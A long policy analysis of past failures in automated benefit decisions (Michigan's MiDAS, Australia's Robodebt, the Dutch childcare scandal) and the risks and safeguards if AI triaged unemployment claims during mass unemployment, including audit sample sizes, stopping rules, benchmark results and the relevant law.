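Australian officials counted a debt based on averaged income as a success, so the scheme's main error made its results look better. In Michigan, the staff who dealt with the consequences of errors were not responsible for the work that produced them. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she did not know about the high error rate and had no power to stop collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. When people phoned her unit with questions about appeals, staff told them to hang up and call another number, because agency policy did not allow transfers. The unit that prepared files for bankruptcy cases did not check whether the fraud findings in those files were valid, and its manager did not know that a computer had made some of the findings.

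Michigan took only seven weeks to find and correct the programming error that let it pay unscreened claims in spring 2020. That error visibly cost the agency money, while a false debt looks like income until someone disputes it. But agencies can also be slow to notice errors that cost them money, such as MiDAS's failure to impose penalties on pandemic claims.

Amsterdam discovered its model's bias within months because the city counted wrong flags against different groups and did not wait for applicants to complain.

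### Did officials already know?

A broken chain matters less if the people in charge already knew about the errors. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that officials knew from the start that Robodebt conflicted with the law. Holmes likewise found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep its lack of a legal basis hidden. The 2014 lawyers had used the cautious phrase "may not be", so an official could at first have thought the question was open. That excuse became much weaker once officials removed averaging from the budget papers, and weaker still after they withheld the advice from the Ombudsman.

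But officials did not always share what they knew. Kyrou notes that the Royal Commission found nobody had told the department's secretary about the adverse tribunal rulings, although the secretary had a legal duty to take account of relevant ones. The secretary had heard about the problem in other ways, including the letter from compliance officer Colleen Taylor.

The Michigan evidence is more mixed. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director, received updates on MiDAS every week or two but testified that she knew of no problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". Stephen Geskey said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud, but it is unclear whether he told her, her predecessor or both. The manager of the computer project testified that he and Geskey had looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud and found it unjustified. All three had been defendants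 in the lawsuit, so each had a reason to minimise their own responsibility.

| Case | What people in charge may not have known | What officials knew or chose, and did not correct |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | How many findings were false | Judges were rejecting most appealed findings. After August 2015, the agency knew the automatic process was faulty but left old findings in force |
| Robodebt | Some ministers did not know about the legal advice | Senior officials knew the legal doubts and continued |
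| Dutch childcare allowance | Ministers thought the CAF 11 case was isolated | The tax office had chosen full cancellation over a milder rule |
| Jobseeker cancellations | Neither agency noticed the effect of the new law until September 2023 | The department continued for almost ten months after its lawyers raised the problem |
| Jobseekers kept too long in the penalty zone | How the error affected each person, perhaps | IT staff found it in April 2020, and the department fixed it in 2023 |

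Counting wrongful decisions and reporting them to senior managers could have helped with the middle column. It would have helped much less with the last column, where claimants needed a court or another outside body that could make the agency stop.

Some conduct falls between ignorance and refusal. Carney cites the sociologist Robert van Krieken, who called Robodebt a case of "systemic, wilful ignorance". An official who leaves legal advice in draft, or avoids an appeal that might produce a binding ruling, can later say truthfully that the law was never settled. This is closer to refusal than to ignorance, because the official knows enough to see which question to avoid.

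A later Australian dispute shows that a department can also resist a ruling openly. In August 2024 the tribunal published a decision that Social Services had wrongly allocated a claimant's earnings to benefit fortnights. The department, which had paused recovery of similar debts, announced in October that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. In December the tribunal's president formally referred the matter as a systemic issue. The council that received the referral decided the following March not to hold an inquiry.

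## What would change if AI sorted claims during mass unemployment

If unemployment rose sharply, many more people would go through systems like those whose errors stayed hidden for years, and they would do so at once. AI itself might cause such a rise. By late 2026 it had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, though it may have begun to reduce employment among young people.

### Job losses so far

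American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

Companies increasingly cite AI when they announce job cuts. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts AI's share of November's announced cuts at 28% and reports that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it, as technology firms do. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, 21% of the total. But Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that announced cuts of all kinds were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. The AI figures also rely on employers' own explanations,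 and some of the plans stretch years ahead, with Procter & Gamble's reductions running to 2030.

Payroll records show more clearly who has lost out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in less exposed ones. That is a fall of about 19% relative to the less exposed occupations (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The economists do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, which shrinks when they account for education.

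The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and graduates who never get a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. AI could therefore harm many young people without causing a surge in claims. California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) reports that claims from occupations highly exposed to AI had not surged statewide by May 2026. But monthly claims from exposed workers with postgraduate degrees rose from 13,000 in November 2022 to between 16,000 and 22,000 from mid-2023.

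### What unemployment agencies could handle

Americans now file about as many new unemployment claims as they did just before the pandemic, when they filed 211,000 a week. Evermore (2026) writes in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* that weekly claims reached 6.6 million in 2020 and nearly every state's computer system crashed. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to fight fraud and make payments faster and fairer. It halved the funding for this work in 2023, and the Trump administration later took back money that states had already received.

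States also tend to enter recessions short of money to run their agencies. Needels, Hock and colleagues (2026), in *Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study*, examined 22 years of accounts and found that shortfalls had built up before both the 2008 and 2020 recessions. Over the whole period, federal funding was at most 3.6% below what states spent. Funding could still have been inadequate, because a state that expects little money may hire fewer people and so spend less.

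State trust funds pay for the benefits. Only 18 states had reserves meeting the minimum federal standard in January 2025, down from 31 before the pandemic, according to Recruiting News Network's *America's layoff safety net was built for a different economy*. A recession could leave many more states in debt, as Michigan was before MiDAS.

Some people who lose their jobs would never file a claim for AI to sort. NELP's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment* reports that the number of recipients fell in several Southeastern and Midwestern states even as hiring slowed. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* says researchers partly blame differences between state rules.

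In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set national minimum standards and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. It would also create a jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others the present system doesn't cover, and "transition wages" for people who have lost their jobs to technology. According to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, the bill was unlikely to pass because Wyden's party did not control the Senate. A companion proposal would tax data centres.

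Wider coverage would help people the current rules exclude, but agencies would have harder questions to answer. Gig workers often have no employer who reports their wages. Transition wages would require someone to decide whether a particular person lost their job because of technology, which even the researchers behind California's tracker cannot tell from claims data. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility criteria among the difficulties of a separate programme for AI job losses, and recommends strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone.

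### A quarter with a million claims

Suppose a state receives 1,000,000 claims in three months and decides 3% of them wrongly. Suppose also that half of these mistakes are wrongful denials, that 7% of the people wrongly denied file an appeal, the same share as in Michigan's fraud cases, and that every appeal succeeds. The table repeats the calculation for a system that decides only 0.5% of claims wrongly.

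| | 3% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decisions | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Errors that surface on appeal | 1,050 | 175 |
| Wrongful denials that nobody challenges | 13,950 | 2,325 |

The better system wrongly denies 12,500 fewer people. Doubling the appeal rate under the worse system would reveal only another 1,050 errors, so improving accuracy helps far more. But 93% of wrongful denials stay hidden under either system. Weekly claims rose about thirtyfold in 2020, and a sixfold rise would be enough for the better system to produce 15,000 wrongful denials a quarter, as many as the worse one did before the surge.

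### What scale adds

An error rate of 0.5% can mean a small risk for everyone or a very large risk for a few people. Caseworkers' mistakes are usually somewhat scattered, since one may misread a payslip that another reads correctly. A model might misread every payslip in a certain format. If 5,000 claimants out of a million had such payslips, the system could get all of them wrong and still be 99.5% accurate, and reapplying would not help them. However, a repeated fault is easier to correct because one successful appeal can lead the agency to every similar case. Australia's Human Services department could have used appeals this way to correct income averaging, but did not.

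The same fault could also affect several states if they used the same tools. Code for America (2026) is working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on tools that caseworkers in different states and counties could reuse. The tools would answer policy questions, review documents and draft letters. Sharing them could spread good practice and spare small agencies the cost of building their own.

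Shared systems would also expose many states to the same fault at once. Suppose ten states each have a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. With independent systems, the chance that at least one state has a fault is 40%, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero. With one shared system, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail together. The expected number of affected states is 0.5 in both cases, but a shared failure would hit far more people at once. Officials also could not discover a shared fault by comparing their results with a neighbouring state's.

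States can make the same mistake even without sharing software. During the pandemic, several misunderstood a federal programme and asked claimants only once whether COVID-19 had put them out of work. The federal government later told the states that they needed a reason for every week. As Evermore recounts, states then had to treat people who did not answer the new question as overpaid, even if they had never received it. An AI model shared by many states could misinterpret a new law just as widely.

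Appeals would grow with the number of claims, even if the AI were accurate. Suppose the state in the example refuses 200,000 of its million claims and 7% of those people appeal, whether or not the refusal was right. Referees would then have 14,000 appeals. Cutting the error rate from 3% to 0.5% would prevent 12,500 wrongful denials but only 875 appeals. If claims tripled, referees would still face more than 39,000 appeals a quarter. An agency that had cut staff because the AI worked well would have fewer people to hear them.

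A wrongful denial would also do more damage when jobs are scarce. Someone refused $330 a week loses $1,320 if they find work after four weeks, but $6,600 if the search takes 20. Relatives who might have helped may be out of work too. However, people who are still unemployed have more reason to open official letters than those who have found work, so Michigan's 7% may be too low for a crisis.

Fraudsters would have AI too. Criminal gangs stole identities on a large scale in 2020, and generative AI can now produce a convincing payslip or employer's letter in seconds. A triage tool that judged documents by their appearance might approve a forged claim and delay an honest one supported by a blurry photograph. Checking the payslip against the employer's wage report would expose an invented job, but not an impostor using a real worker's details. An agency that discovered such fraud during a crisis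 would be tempted to freeze claims in bulk, as Michigan and California did.

### What today's AI could do better

Modern AI could remove one cause of the earlier failures. Michigan and Australia averaged income partly because collecting payslips and working out earnings week by week took too much staff time. Software that reads payslips can do the correct calculation with little staff time. It would not help claimants who no longer have their payslips, or an agency whose rules still require averaging.

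AI could also ask for a missing fact before an official refuses the claim. Michigan's fixed questionnaire made claimants choose among incriminating answers, whereas a chatbot could ask which week a wage covered or whether a shift had been cancelled. It could also explain decisions, in a notice that states the wages used, where they came from, the calculation and what evidence would change the result. The explanation must come from the record of the decision, because a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in it.

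The largest gain might come from checking every refusal. Suppose a second tool reviews the 200,000 refusals in the example, of which 15,000 are wrong, and it catches 60% of the wrongful ones and mistakenly flags 10% of the rest. Staff would reopen 27,500 files and find 9,000 wrongful refusals, about one in every three files. That is more than eight times as many as appeals would reveal. A false alarm would only waste staff time. The same tool could look for people receiving too little, but it would probably miss many errors if it relied on the model that made the original decisions.

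### How well language models apply the rules

In 2025, language models were poor at finding out whether someone qualified for a benefit. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced a test in which a model questions a simulated person about details such as their work and time in foster care, then decides which public programmes they qualify for. An agent designed for the task achieved an F1 score of only about 56 out of 100. To score high, a system must find most of the eligible people and usually be right when it declares someone eligible.

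By 2026 the best models could apply simple rules perfectly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on two requirements for British citizenship, which are structured like benefit rules. Every frontier model that took the English-language test scored 100%, while the cheaper GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. But the paper is mainly about harder rules that have exceptions to exceptions, which are common in benefits law.

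The most relevant test is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which contains 459 realistic questions about SNAP, with marking guides that policy experts checked. In June 2026 the best model scored 68.1%. By 12 October, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%. In June, letting models ask questions in conversation raised the average score by 24.5 percentage points, while web search alone added only 4.5. Much of the difficulty was evidently in finding out about the claimant, which also makes human interviews important.

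Models did worst on denials and fraud, averaging about 41% on each, but there were only three questions on denials and six on fraud. The average of about 55% on income is more reliable because it comes from 43 questions. It is also more worrying, because mistakes about income caused many of the earlier false debts. Models also did poorly on local procedures, recent changes in the law, and questions that combined several rules.

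Strong and weak models mostly had trouble with the same stages of the benefits process, so states that bought models from different companies might still make similar mistakes.

The 77% score cannot be read as a 23% error rate for an agency using AI, because the models advised simulated members of the public and had no access to an agency's internal manuals or records. Many real claims are also simpler than the test questions. Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not yet reliable sources of SNAP advice, but its results are weaker evidence about a specialised tool working from complete files.

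Human caseworkers also make many mistakes. Without help, the Los Angeles caseworkers in the chatbot experiment got only about half of their SNAP questions right, though they took a different test. Gosciak and colleagues based those questions on mistakes that government eligibility workers, who have more training in SNAP, had made in real cases.

Price could determine which model a state buys. On Vals AI's October list, Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9% for eight cents. If each claim cost as much as one test, a million claims would cost $3.95 million with the better model and $80,000 with the cheaper one. The difference would pay for about 12,000 weekly benefits of $330, so the cheaper model could easily cost claimants more in lost benefits than it saved the state.

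Average scores can also hide unequal treatment. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models' factual answers can depend on how a person writes, and its tests included 100 questions about benefit eligibility. It tested older models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, so the effect's size may have changed. Written applications would still expose every claimant to this risk, even if they left out nationality or gender.

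### How far the old cases predict

Famous scandals are a poor guide to how often automation fails. Suppose 100 agencies automate and ten fail badly. If journalists investigate eight of the failures and five of the successes, 62% of the well-known systems will have failed, although the true failure rate is 10%. Undetected failures have the opposite effect, making failure look rarer than it is. Australia unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments for 17 months before anyone noticed, and other agencies may have similar faults that nobody has found.

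The cases are also weak evidence about language models, because none of the large scandals involved one, and a better model would not have corrected the official decisions behind them. They are better evidence about agencies than about software, and agencies have changed less than AI has.

The table ranks predictions about AI triage from the best supported to the worst.

| Prediction | Support | Reason |
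|---|---|---|
| Most wrongful denials would never reach an appeal | Strong | Few people appealed in Michigan, California or Australia, with different systems and rules |
| Accurate AI would still carry out an unlawful or harsh policy | Strong | Officials' rules caused most of the harm in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands |
| Agencies would swing between paying with few checks and freezing honest claims | Fairly strong | Michigan and California did both, but in a single crisis with unusual federal programmes |
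| States would look harder for overpayments than for wrongful denials | Moderate | SNAP's penalties encourage it, but the early effect on caseloads is unclear |
| Staff would approve many of the AI's mistakes | Moderate | Michigan's investigators and the caseworker experiment suggest it, but specialists may do better |
| One fault would hit several states at once | Weak | It is plausible and models have similar weaknesses, but no AI case has yet shown it |
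| AI would wrongly refuse more people than staff would | Very weak | Models are improving quickly, and staff make many mistakes too |

Critics of automation most often need the last prediction to make their case, but it has the least evidence behind it. Official checks already find that many American unemployment denials, made by a mix of people and automated systems, are improper. A good model could plausibly do better. Amsterdam compared its model with caseworkers, but only on whom to investigate. To settle the question, an agency would have to give the same claims to the AI and to experienced staff, have independent experts decide the correct answers, and count how many eligible people each had refused.

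## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Claimants need protection from mistakes by both AI and staff, whichever would refuse more eligible people. Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from judging which ones would have stopped known failures, rather than from trials. On that evidence, some popular safeguards look weaker than cheap ones that get less attention.

| Safeguard | Failure it fits best | Support | Extra cost in a surge |
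|---|---|---|---|
| Software may grant but not refuse | Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Moderate | High |
| Payment continues during a dispute | California's frozen claims | Moderate | Mostly money, not staff |
| The agency must prove a debt | Robodebt | Strong | Moderate |
| A person can overrule the software | Australia's aged-care tool | Mixed | High |
| Notices give reasons | Michigan's unexplained accusations | Moderate | Low |
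| Lawyers test software after each amendment | Australia's jobseeker cancellations | Strong | Low |
| Independent auditors check random cases | Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Strong | Very low |
| The system stops at a preset error level | Slow responses to known faults | Moderate | Depends on what stops |

### Letting software grant but not refuse

Social Security Scotland, which runs Scotland's devolved benefits, uses automated decisions only when they favour the claimant. For Scottish Child Payment, a computer makes the award if the applicant meets the criteria. If not, a caseworker assesses the application, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*.

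This rule would have blocked the 40,195 fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone. It would also have put an official in charge of each unlawful jobseeker cancellation in Australia, but an official unaware of the new legal question might still have cancelled the payment. It would not have helped Dutch parents, because staff applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves.

In a surge, the software could pay straightforward claims at once, but refusals would pile up. In the earlier state with a million claims and 200,000 refusals in three months, spending 30 minutes on each refusal would take 100,000 hours of work, or about 190 full-time staff for the quarter.

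An agency could follow a rule that a person must check refusals and still leave people without money by never deciding their claims. People with irregular wages would probably wait longest, because their claims would be the hardest for software to approve. Requiring the agency to pay provisionally after a deadline would limit these delays. Automatic awards can also be too small, so someone has to check the amounts as well as the refusals.

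The effect of a ban on automated refusals also depends on what counts as a decision. The British benefits department, DWP, says it automates only processing steps, not decisions, but *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, concludes that this automation often leads to significant errors. If a computer miscalculates someone's income and an official refuses the claim because of it, the ban would not prevent the refusal.

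### Paying while a dispute is open

California stopped paying 1.1 million claims and later found that 600,000 of them were legitimate. If the state had kept paying while it checked, those claimants would not have lost weeks of income.

When Michigan settled the federal lawsuit over its automatic findings in 2017, it agreed to a narrower protection, which was to delay collection while a claimant's appeal was pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). This would have protected Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency took before resolving his protest. But it would not protect people who never appeal, and claimants had appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings. Delaying collection until the agency has reached the claimant would protect many more.

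An agency can check a claimant's identity before the first payment and keep paying during most other disputes. The identity check should come first because the state rarely recovers money once a criminal has collected it in someone else's name, as the pandemic showed. Fraud is a much weaker reason to withhold payment when the agency knows who the claimant is and the dispute is over, say, whether they quit or were laid off. The U.S. Department of Labor has announced funding to help states pay for using its identity-verification services.

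Suppose an agency disputes 100,000 claims from people whose identity it has confirmed, each dispute takes four weeks, and 10% of the claimants turn out to be ineligible. At $330 a week, paying everyone while the disputes are open costs $132 million, of which $13.2 million goes to ineligible people. Paying nobody withholds nearly $119 million from eligible people, which does far more damage even if the agency recovers none of the $13.2 million.

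Identity checks will miss some impostors, so the size of the first payment also matters. During the pandemic, a new claimant in Michigan could collect more than $19,000 at once because of backdating. If 10,000 impostors had done so, the state would have lost $190 million. If the state had capped the first payment at $1,448, the usual amount before the pandemic, and checked the backdated weeks before paying more, it would have lost about $14.5 million. Honest claimants would have waited for some of their money but would have had something to live on.

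A cap on how much of each payment the agency can withhold protects claimants who lose the dispute. Someone who owes $1,320 for four weeks of benefits and still qualifies for $330 a week could repay 10% of each payment, or $33, for 40 weeks. Without a cap, the agency could withhold the whole benefit for four weeks. With one, the government would wait longer for its money and lose some of it when people left the programme. The cap need not cover proven fraud. The case for these limits is based on arithmetic and the experience of the pandemic, not on trials, so it is uncertain how fraudsters would adapt.

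Agencies could undermine a pay-first rule by treating every discrepancy as a reason to doubt the claimant's identity. In May 2020 Michigan held 640,000 claims over identity queries, and it later estimated that 7% to 8% of the claims with certain types of query were fraudulent. Identity checks therefore need a time limit and an alternative for people who cannot complete them online.

### Keeping the burden of proof on the agency

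Robodebt could not have operated on the same scale if the department had needed evidence of what each person earned in each fortnight. Michigan provides the best evidence for this requirement. When the state's agency reviewed the fraud findings that staff had handled, it made most of its reversals because it now needed weekly wage figures and often could not get them. In the 2017 settlement, it agreed to collect employers' records in a form that let it assign wages to a particular week.

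An agency can reasonably ask claimants for payslips, since the employer may have closed, and expect new applicants to supply the facts of their claim. The burden of proof matters most when the agency wants to stop a benefit or take money back. In those cases, the agency should not treat a claimant's silence as evidence of a debt, because its letter may never have arrived.

During a surge, an agency could not gather pay records for every discrepancy and would have to leave small ones alone. Ignoring them would cost less than it appears, since Robodebt pursued nearly every discrepancy and spent A$2.39 for each dollar it saved. Software that reads payslips would also make proper checks cheaper.

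Officials can leave the burden of proof on the agency in law while shifting it to recipients in practice. Australian lawyers did this in 2017 when they approved income averaging "as a last resort", because that condition was met whenever someone failed to provide information. A useful rule would specify what evidence the agency must have before it claims a debt, such as a pay record for the weeks in question.

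### A person with time and power to overrule

From November 2025, Australian assessors had to enter older people's details into a tool that determined how much care funding they could receive. The assessors could not change the result. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, though that figure does not show how many results were wrong. The review process was badly designed. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by an independent member of parliament, reports that reviewers could only reassess the person and enter the information into the tool again. A review would therefore repeat any error in the tool's formula.

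New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) has a better rule. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* requires reviews to be done by people who can correct the decision and consider facts the software did not.

Letting staff overrule automated decisions achieves little unless they have enough time and a reason to do so. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings its investigators had handled, and in the Los Angeles experiment caseworkers often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. A surge makes this worse because managers with growing backlogs will find it hard to resist shortening reviews. Cutting the time spent on each of the state's 200,000 refusals from 30 minutes to five would reduce the work from 100,000 hours to under 17,000.

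Agencies can also discourage staff from overruling a tool by requiring a manager's approval, as Michigan's consultants proposed, or allow them to overrule only its worst mistakes. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) criticizes Australia's belated fix for the aged-care tool for covering only results that are "clearly incorrect".

To test whether human review works, an agency could mix deliberately wrong drafts into the reviewers' files and remove them before any decision goes out. If reviewers approved 12 of 20, the agency would know that its reviewers were missing most errors of that kind. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the software is less informative, because a low number could also mean that the software is accurate.

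### Plain notices with reasons

Better notices would have helped people like Lillian Scott, who could not work out from six notices what Michigan accused her of, but they would not have solved the whole problem. In the earlier illustration, 101 of 1,000 wronged claimants eventually won. If the share who received the notice rose from 80% to 95%, and the share of recipients who understood that it might be wrong rose from 60% to 80%, about 160 would win and about 840 would still bear the mistake.

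Telling claimants how a decision was reached matters more than telling them a computer was involved. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts federal laws, considers it good practice to require agencies to tell each person when an automated system made the decision. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes a case in which claimants needed more than that. After Arkansas adopted an algorithm to allocate home care, a disabled man named Ledgerwood had his paid care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. To contest such a cut, a person needs to know which assessment answers reduced the hours and by how much.

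Software can produce these explanations cheaply, even in a surge, if it draws them from the record of the decision. Michigan's settlement added a simple improvement by having fraud findings sent by post as well as email. The easiest way to weaken the safeguard is to replace individual reasons with a general web page, and many agencies lack even that. When Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they automated them.

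### Checking the software after each amendment

Australia's jobseeker cancellations became unlawful when parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law and nobody updated the software. A simple test could have caught this. Lawyers would write a set of fictional cases and decide the correct outcome of each under the amended law. In one, a claimant in the penalty zone misses a third appointment without a good excuse and is at risk of homelessness. Under the new wording, the system should wait for an official to decide whether cancellation is appropriate. The old software would have failed the test by cancelling the payment.

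Lawyers should work out the correct answers for test cases from the law itself, not from the agency's own business rules, which DEWR, the department responsible, used for its tests. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), an Australian consultation paper, warns that programmers can introduce errors by misunderstanding the law as well as by mistyping.

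The test would take a small team a few days, and governments need it most in a crisis, when they write new benefit rules in a hurry. Michigan overpaid an estimated $3.9 billion on pandemic claims after using eligibility guidelines that federal law did not allow.

The test would have been much less useful against Robodebt, because lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began and officials went ahead anyway. Agencies can also leave unwelcome advice in draft, as happened in 2018. Sending the test results directly to an outside auditor would make them harder to suppress.

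### How many cases an auditor needs

A random audit does not depend on claimants to notice a mistake, and it can be surprisingly small. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen decision is right is 0.95. The chance that 59 are all right is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 4.8%. Checking 59 cases therefore gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. In general, if a share *p* of decisions is wrong, then

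chance of finding at least one error in *n* cases = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 44% (Michigan, reversed after staff handling) | 6 |
| 70% (Michigan, all reviewed findings) | 3 |
| 85% (Michigan, reversed computer-only findings) | 2 |

Checking 20 random findings would have shown Michigan how bad its system was, which a single mistake could not. Because 70% of findings were wrong, an auditor would have had a 98% chance of finding at least ten mistakes in the sample. If only 5% had been wrong, finding ten or more would have been practically impossible. The agency issued automatic findings for 22 months, although a few days of checking could have exposed the problem.

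The required sample size depends on the error rate and barely on the number of claims, so 59 cases are still enough if claims rise tenfold. Reviewing them at two hours each takes 118 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. As a crisis grows, the staff time per claim falls more than it does for any other safeguard.

Auditors should sample refusals and debts separately from payments. In the state with a million claims, 15,000 people are wrongly refused, which is 1.5% of all claims but 7.5% of refusals. To have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal, an auditor would need to sample 199 cases from all claims but only 39 from refusals. Auditors should also sample small groups separately, because a general sample can miss faults that affect only them. If software misreads a payslip format used by 0.5% of claimants, a general sample of 59 has only a 26% chance of including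 one of those claimants.

An audit fails if the auditor checks the wrong thing. Checking whether Robodebt's computer had averaged income correctly would have led an auditor to approve nearly every debt. But an auditor who looked for the official's second decision could have discovered the unlawful jobseeker cancellations from a single file. Auditors can also add to the pressure on claimants. Michigan's Auditor General criticised the unemployment agency in 2011 for missing fraud and overpayments, and later criticised the system the agency had built to find them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman dropped his questions about Robodebt's legality after officials misled him. Auditors therefore need direct access to files and legal advice, and they should count wrongful denials as carefully as lost money.

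### A preset error level that stops the system

Finding errors is not enough if nobody is required to correct them. Official US reviews have found for years that many unemployment denials are improper, yet states have kept issuing denials in much the same way.

A stopping rule commits an agency in advance to suspending automatic refusals if audits find too many errors. Suppose auditors check 100 random refusals each month, and the agency must suspend automatic refusals if at least ten are wrong. The chance of a stop in any month is about 3% if the true error rate is 5%, 55% if it is 10%, and 94% if it is 15%. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so even if the error rate stays at 5%, there is a 29% chance of at least one stop over a year. To reduce false alarms, the agency could immediately check another 100 refusals after a first bad result, though this would leave a faulty system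 running a little longer.

Which functions a shutdown rule suspends matters as much as when it takes effect. Shutting down the whole system in a recession could leave hundreds of thousands of people unpaid. A safer rule would suspend automated refusals, fraud findings and debt collection but let the software keep approving claims.

Amsterdam shows that a condition set in advance can work, since the city ended its pilot when it could not rule out discrimination. But the city did not yet depend on the model, and stopping is much harder for an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers.

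New Zealand's standard requires the ministry to monitor the system regularly and to correct any problem "as soon as practicable" or bring staff back into the process, but it sets no numerical limit on errors. Until the problem is corrected, a senior official called the business owner accepts the risk, though it is claimants who would go without money. A numerical limit would be harder to interpret loosely, but officials could still weaken it by defining errors narrowly, much as averaged debts were counted as successes under Robodebt. The limit and the definition should therefore be public before the system starts.

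### The European Union's AI Act and privacy law

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Such systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Before using one, public bodies must also assess how it is likely to affect people's rights.

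These duties do not apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to tie the start to the completion of technical standards, but the member states and parliament chose a fixed date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

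Systems already on the market before December 2027 get a further grace period unless their design changes significantly. The 2024 Act set August 2030 as the final deadline for compliance for those used by public authorities. A government that bought a triage tool during a recession in early 2027 might therefore not have to comply for years.

The Act would probably not have covered Michigan's fraud rules or Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would have covered the Dutch risk score, and its required bias checks might have exposed the effect of nationality. It would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule that turned a €450 debt into a €9,000 one.

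The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers simple programs as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. If Article 22 had applied in Michigan, it could have blocked the computer-only fraud findings, but not the findings in the 22,589 cases that investigators also handled.

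Article 22 has applied since May 2018, but it did not stop the Dutch demands, which continued until October 2019. Staff decided to make those demands. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice widened the rule, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. The ruling could help claimants whose caseworkers almost always follow the software. It is less likely to cover a score that only selects files for a genuine check.

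### American due process and federal guidance

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not end a person's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The recipient must receive notice of the reasons and be able to present evidence and challenge witnesses. An impartial official must base the decision on the law and that evidence. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to require a full hearing before the government ended disability benefits. The protection therefore varies with the benefit and what the claimant stands to lose.

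*Goldberg* prohibits cutting off people's welfare before explaining why. It fit MiDAS poorly because many of the accused were no longer receiving benefits and instead faced seizure of their wages and tax refunds. Due process still required notice and a chance to respond, but claimants had to sue to enforce those rights. The lawsuits took years and did not settle whether Michigan's notices were constitutional.

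The Department of Labor's 2015 ban on fully automatic fraud findings is much more specific. It would have stopped MiDAS's worst practice if the department had issued and enforced it before 2013. The department has since withdrawn a different letter, on equitable access to unemployment insurance, according to its *UIPL 08-26*.

The White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. According to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025), the rules require testing before deployment and other precautions for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output serves as a basis for decisions about access to government programmes. Human review does not by itself exempt a system, and an agency must stop using any system that fails to meet the minimum practices. But senior officials can waive individual requirements.

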